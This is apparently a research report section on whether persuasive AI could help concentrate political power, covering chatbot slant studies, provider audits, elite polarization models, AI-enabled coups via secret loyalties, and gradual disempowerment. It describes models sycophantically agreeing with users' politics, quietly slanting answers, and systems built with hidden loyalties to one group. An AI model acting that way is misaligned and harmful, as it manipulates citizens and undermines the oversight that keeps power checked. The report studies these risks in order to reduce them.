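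Frontier AI would probably help regimes that control the channel, though it is less clear by how much. A regime can make chatbots repeat its version of events, but most of its citizens already hear that version elsewhere. Uncensored models that run on a laptop could help its opponents. However, the Beijing experiment suggests that access alone would not lead many people to seek out sensitive news. The Weimar governments and Pinochet lost power despite controlling broadcasting, so a gain in support would not guarantee that a regime survived.

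Countries can also move from one setting to another. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) asked 568 political scientists what the US political system would be like in 2032. On average, they gave a 27% chance of unfair elections with weak checks on those in power, and an 8% chance that voters would be unable to remove their leaders. The question was not about AI, and these experts have been too pessimistic in the past. Even so, this report's forecasts for open elections may not apply to the United States for long.

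Several observations would justify changing the probabilities:

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% of the voters a campaign contacts talk to its chatbot, up from about 1% | Double the chances of a substantial gain in open elections |
| Two or three large trials in real general elections find no effect on votes | Raise "no substantial net gain" in open elections to about 95% |
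| A restricted model beats the best public one by 10 points in the same experiment | Raise the incumbents' chance under unequal access to about 20% |
| A popular assistant begins to favour one party's candidates | Raise the chance for that party, whether it governs or not |
| Uncensored models become popular under a regime that censors its media | Lower the regime's chance of a substantial gain to about 20% |

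The most useful evidence would come from trials that randomly invite some voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot, then compare everyone invited with everyone else. The invited group would include people who ignored the invitation, as most probably would. CBS News reports that campaigns are using AI texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so records of replies will not be enough. Primaries in safe seats would be a good place for the first trials, because a small effect on votes is most likely to change the winner there.

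## What does this imply for the risk of power concentration?

A governing party that gains a point or two from AI persuasion will win more elections, but voters can still remove it. Power concentration is a larger change, in which political control shifts to a small group that others can no longer check or remove.

### Winning more often and escaping removal

Suppose a governing party expects 50% of the vote in a two-party contest at every election, and results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. The party then has a 3% chance of winning five elections in a row. If AI persuasion adds one point to its expected vote each time, that chance rises to about 8%. AI persuasion would have to add 8 points at every election, rather than one, to give the party a 90% chance.

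Persuasion would have to supply those 8 points for about twenty years, through recessions and scandals, while opponents copied the tools. Nothing in the record of earlier technologies suggests this is likely where elections are free.

Rulers who escape removal usually win power once and then change the rules. In 2010 Fidesz won 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, which let it write a new constitution and election law on its own. Voters still removed it in 2026. The Nazis had failed to win a majority, but in 1933 they used emergency powers, arrests and a ban on other parties to ensure that voters could no longer remove them.

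A small persuasive effect could matter a great deal if it tipped a close election towards a group willing to dismantle the checks on its power. Persuasion could also work on the people who might stop that group, such as judges, election officials and army officers. Experiments have tested whether AI can change opinions, win donations and collect signatures, but not whether it can persuade an officer to accept a cancelled election. That would be much harder than changing someone's view on the minimum wage, though the group would need to persuade far fewer people.

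### Users with the best access

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. In the first, power goes to whoever can obtain and use the most capable systems. Those are likely to be the companies, campaigns and states that already spend heavily on shaping opinion.

Special training in persuasion could widen their lead. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* quotes a warning from the researchers who ran the 2025 British experiments that privileged access to such training could concentrate power further. But the advantage would last only until others learned the technique.

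Public models differ too little in persuasiveness to give anyone lasting control, especially while so few voters talk to campaigns' chatbots. A restricted model could do so only if it were far more persuasive than its rivals, reached most of the electorate and stayed exclusive for years.

### Providers that choose what their models argue for

In the second route, both sides have the same access, and the model provider gains power by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This is the more serious worry because the provider already has an audience and can affect all of its users at once by changing the model.

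The provider route works only if slanted answers change the views of people who were not looking to be persuaded. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant used a randomly assigned chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither, and was not told about the slant. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services, then revised their decision after discussing it with the chatbot.

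Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Noticing the slant did not reduce its effect. In a second task, on obscure political topics, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties towards some liberal positions.

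The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, and participants had little reason to defend a view on an imaginary city's budget. But other studies found similar effects. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one answer changed both what they wrote and the views they expressed afterwards. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that framing US defence spending around particular values was enough to change people's choices about it.

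A provider may influence political opinions without intending to. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were accurate. A provider could therefore favour one side through its choice of facts and emphasis, and fact-checking would not detect it.

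Talking with AI models can also change voters' views of candidates. Yujin Potter and colleagues asked 935 registered American voters to discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with models that nobody had instructed to persuade. About a fifth of the participants who supported Donald Trump became less supportive of him.

Suppose 40% of voters get political information from one assistant. Its slant would have to change the votes of 2.5% of them to shift the national vote by one point. It would have to change the votes of 20% to produce the 8-point shift in the earlier example, with no rival assistant pushing the other way. A provider could plausibly decide a close election with much less influence than it would need to make a government impossible to remove.

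So far, models' leanings have not obviously decided elections. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that models leaned left around the time of Germany's 2025 federal election, but the result was very different from the models' preferences. The study had no data on how many voters used chatbots or trusted them, so a smaller influence is possible.

AI may also undermine political loyalty more easily than it builds it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. If the result holds for newer models, a government could use AI to make opponents less sure of their views, but would struggle to create devoted supporters. Doubt alone might keep opponents at home, though rivals could use the same method on the government's supporters.

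### What providers do now

Providers already make different choices about politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with AI systems from six developers. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked for the system's view on an issue, then pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT tended to agree with whoever was asking, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35% of the time but almost never answered anyone else, and it did not adjust its answers to agree with them. xAI's Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. All the systems would agree with users about pineapple on pizza, so they were able to take sides despite their caution about politics.

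A system that agrees with everybody does not favour one party, although it may make people more certain of what they already think. A system that agrees with only one side is more worrying, and a provider can introduce this change unannounced. Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. The average position barely changed, so a test that measured only the average would have missed the difference.

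Some providers are more open about wanting to change the information people receive. xAI presented Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia, as a response to bias in Wikipedia. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Many were nearly the same, but where they differed substantially, Grokipedia's version tended to be further right.

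AI providers' published rules on political use mostly restrict customers. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying with its models. Anthropic relaxed its broad ban in September 2025 to allow political writing, but still prohibited deceiving voters and targeting them for campaigns. Neither policy would stop a company from giving its own model a political slant.

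OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies want their models to behave, are more relevant to that risk. But Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of how they shape political answers. An outsider usually can't tell whether a slant comes from training, a hidden instruction or a filter that changes the answer before the user sees it.

### Two effects that could spread power

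Hackenburg and his co-authors also describe two effects in the opposite direction. One is that cheap advocacy could help small groups. This would weaken the access route but not the provider route, because a group that relies on someone else's model can lose it, or find that the model won't argue for its cause.

The other is that people could become better informed. That depends on whether AI gives them accurate information, and on what they would have read or heard otherwise. In Hackenburg's experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so they could not easily have chosen the more accurate source.

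Better information does most to counter concentrated power when it reveals something rulers want to hide from citizens. Mobile internet seems to have done this by exposing corruption. A chatbot could do the same, but only if its provider allows it and the government cannot stop the provider. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes the opposite case, in which DeepSeek's model defended suppressing parents' protests after a lead-poisoning scandal in China.

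### Why a ruler might want a divided public

The routes so far assume that rulers want as much support as possible. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, shows mathematically why they might prefer an evenly split public. In the model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period and needs the support of at least half the public. It can pay to change public opinion, which then stays the same until the elite changes it again. The elite's preferred policy can change at random between periods.

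A two-period example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose getting the policy it wants is worth 1 to the elite, and changing public opinion costs

cost = k × (change in support)²

where k is higher when persuasion is more expensive. The elite wants a policy that 80% of the public supports, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next time.

If k is 25, moving opinion by 20 points costs 1, as much as the policy is worth. Bringing support down from 80% to 50% would cost more than that, even in two stages, so the elite leaves opinion alone. If k falls to 10, the elite does better to start moving opinion now, in case it changes its mind about the policy. Reducing support to 70% costs 0.1 now, and there is an even chance that the elite will need the remaining 20 points later, at a cost of 0.4, so the expected total is 0.3. Waiting, and moving opinion all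 30 points only if needed, would cost 0.9 half the time, or 0.45 on average.

A divided public is therefore a form of insurance for an elite, because the majority is easy to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and that opinion moves towards one faster when persuasion is easier. "Polarized" here means evenly divided, and does not imply that the two halves hate each other.

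A rival elite changes these incentives because it can sway a divided public just as easily. Suppose k is 25, 60% of the public supports the policy the current elite wants, and a rival that always wants the opposite will govern next. The rival would find it worthwhile to overturn any majority below 70%. The current elite can prevent this by raising support to 70%, at a cost of 0.25. There is an even chance that the current elite will still want the policy when the rival governs, so this protection is worth 0.5. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock", and it gives the elite a reason to unite the public.

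Cheaper persuasion makes a semi-lock harder to achieve. With the persuasion cost parameter k at 10, the current elite would need about 82% support to deter its rival. With k below 4, even unanimous support would not be enough. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, both elites move the public back to an even split when persuasion is very cheap, because neither can stop the other from reversing its policies. Persuasive AI may therefore prevent either side from locking in its position if both have it.

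We cannot use the model to judge whether an elite could escape removal, because Kunievsky assumes either that one elite always rules or that two take turns. The model also leaves out opposition campaigns and independent media, since only the elite in office can change opinion.

In the experiments, most of AI's effect on opinion faded within months, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. If support rose from 60% to 70% and then fell back at that rate, it could be below 62% by the time a rival took office. The elite would then have to keep paying for persuasion, and would get less for its money from either dividing or uniting the public.

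### Do rulers still need to persuade people?

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can ignore orders and workers can strike. Persuasion is one way to secure cooperation, alongside pay and fear, but AI might let rulers do without that cooperation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later relied on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, weapons design, hacking and persuasion.

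In the last of these scenarios, persuasion is just one of the abilities involved, and the other two scenarios could succeed without changing public opinion. An army of loyal machines would obey its commander without being persuaded. Persuasion could still matter beforehand, because somebody has to agree to put AI in charge of weapons and government offices. Those people might be a few hundred legislators, generals and officials, so the difficulty of reaching millions of voters would no longer offer much protection.

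*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup or any plan to seize power. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. If AI did most of this work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens, and elections could continue but matter less and less.

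They compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so a new source of revenue need not destroy institutions that already work. However, AI would make a state even less dependent on its citizens than oil does if it also replaced the police and soldiers.

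In Kulveit's account, AI-driven culture and propaganda could make it harder for people to organise resistance, but the main argument would hold even if AI persuaded nobody. Control might also pass to institutions and AI systems that no human really directs, rather than to a small group.

How soon any of this could happen depends on how quickly AI can replace people in these jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Partial replacement could still weaken a check on rulers. Chinese police forces, for example, still need many people, but they hired fewer officers after buying facial-recognition AI.

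| Route to lasting control | Whose cooperation it needs | Role of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Winning every free election | Voters | Essential, but its effects are far too small so far |
| Winning once, then changing the rules | Voters, then legislators, judges and officials | Helpful, and possibly decisive in a close election |
| A coup with loyal AI systems | Those who approve and install the systems | Helpful beforehand, marginal afterwards |
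| The state gradually ceasing to need its citizens | Governments and companies that adopt AI | Marginal |

Persuasion therefore seems most dangerous as a way to gain office or win approval for automation. It becomes less important as rulers need fewer people. A government that watched only for AI propaganda could miss more direct ways AI might help someone seize power.

### What could reduce the risk?

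Equal access to the best models would address the risk that one group gains power by having better models than everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing frontier systems among several groups so that none has a monopoly. The main objection is that sharing a capable model also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Equal access also wouldn't stop a provider from slanting the model everyone uses.

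Limits on the political use of AI models could stop a rich campaign from exploiting a better model. But they are hard to enforce, because a campaign can switch to another provider or a freely available model. Strict limits might also hurt challengers most, since a governing party can still rely on its staff and media coverage.

Disclosure can mean telling people that they are talking to AI or warning them that it is biased. Labels on AI-written messages did not reduce their persuasive effect in a study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Warnings about bias work better. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. People who saw the warning wrote longer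 replies and argued more.

This is better evidence than Fisher's finding that noticing a slant did not help, because DiGiuseppe and Robison chose at random who saw the warning. But the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect despite the warning. It was also arguing for the consensus view among economists, so the warning helped people hold on to mistaken beliefs. A government could use the same kind of warning to discredit an assistant that was telling the truth about it.

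Audits for political slant address the provider route most directly. Timoneda argues that these audits need to use realistic conversations, vary the user's identity and count refusals. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic's uses paired prompts that request opposing positions. Both examine single replies, so they could miss a model that changes its behaviour once it has inferred who the user is. Audits also have to be repeated for each new model version.

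The main objection to audits is that somebody has to define neutrality. If the government does so, the incumbent gains influence over every model it audits. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from December 2025 that the United States would require companies selling AI to federal agencies to measure political bias. Kulveit and his co-authors see a similar risk in regulation generally, because giving the state more control over AI's influence on culture could make it harder for citizens to control the state. Several independent auditors with published methods would be safer than one official test.

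Competition among providers lets users switch if one model becomes slanted, but it protects them less if the competitors lean the same way. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire, although another study found that models mostly voted like moderates on real Swiss referendums. People may also choose an assistant that agrees with them, as readers of partisan newspapers did. That could divide the public without putting any single provider in control. Competition fails more seriously when one government can pressure all the providers at once.

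None of these remedies would stop a coup by AI systems that were already loyal to one person. To prevent one, Davidson and his co-authors propose rules against AI helping with coups, checks for secret loyalties and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. Anthropic's constitution instructs its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The reasoning is that soldiers and officials have often been able to stop such attempts by refusing to take part, so AI that replaces them should refuse too. But whoever controls a model's training can remove such a rule, so outside checks and independent suppliers would still be necessary.
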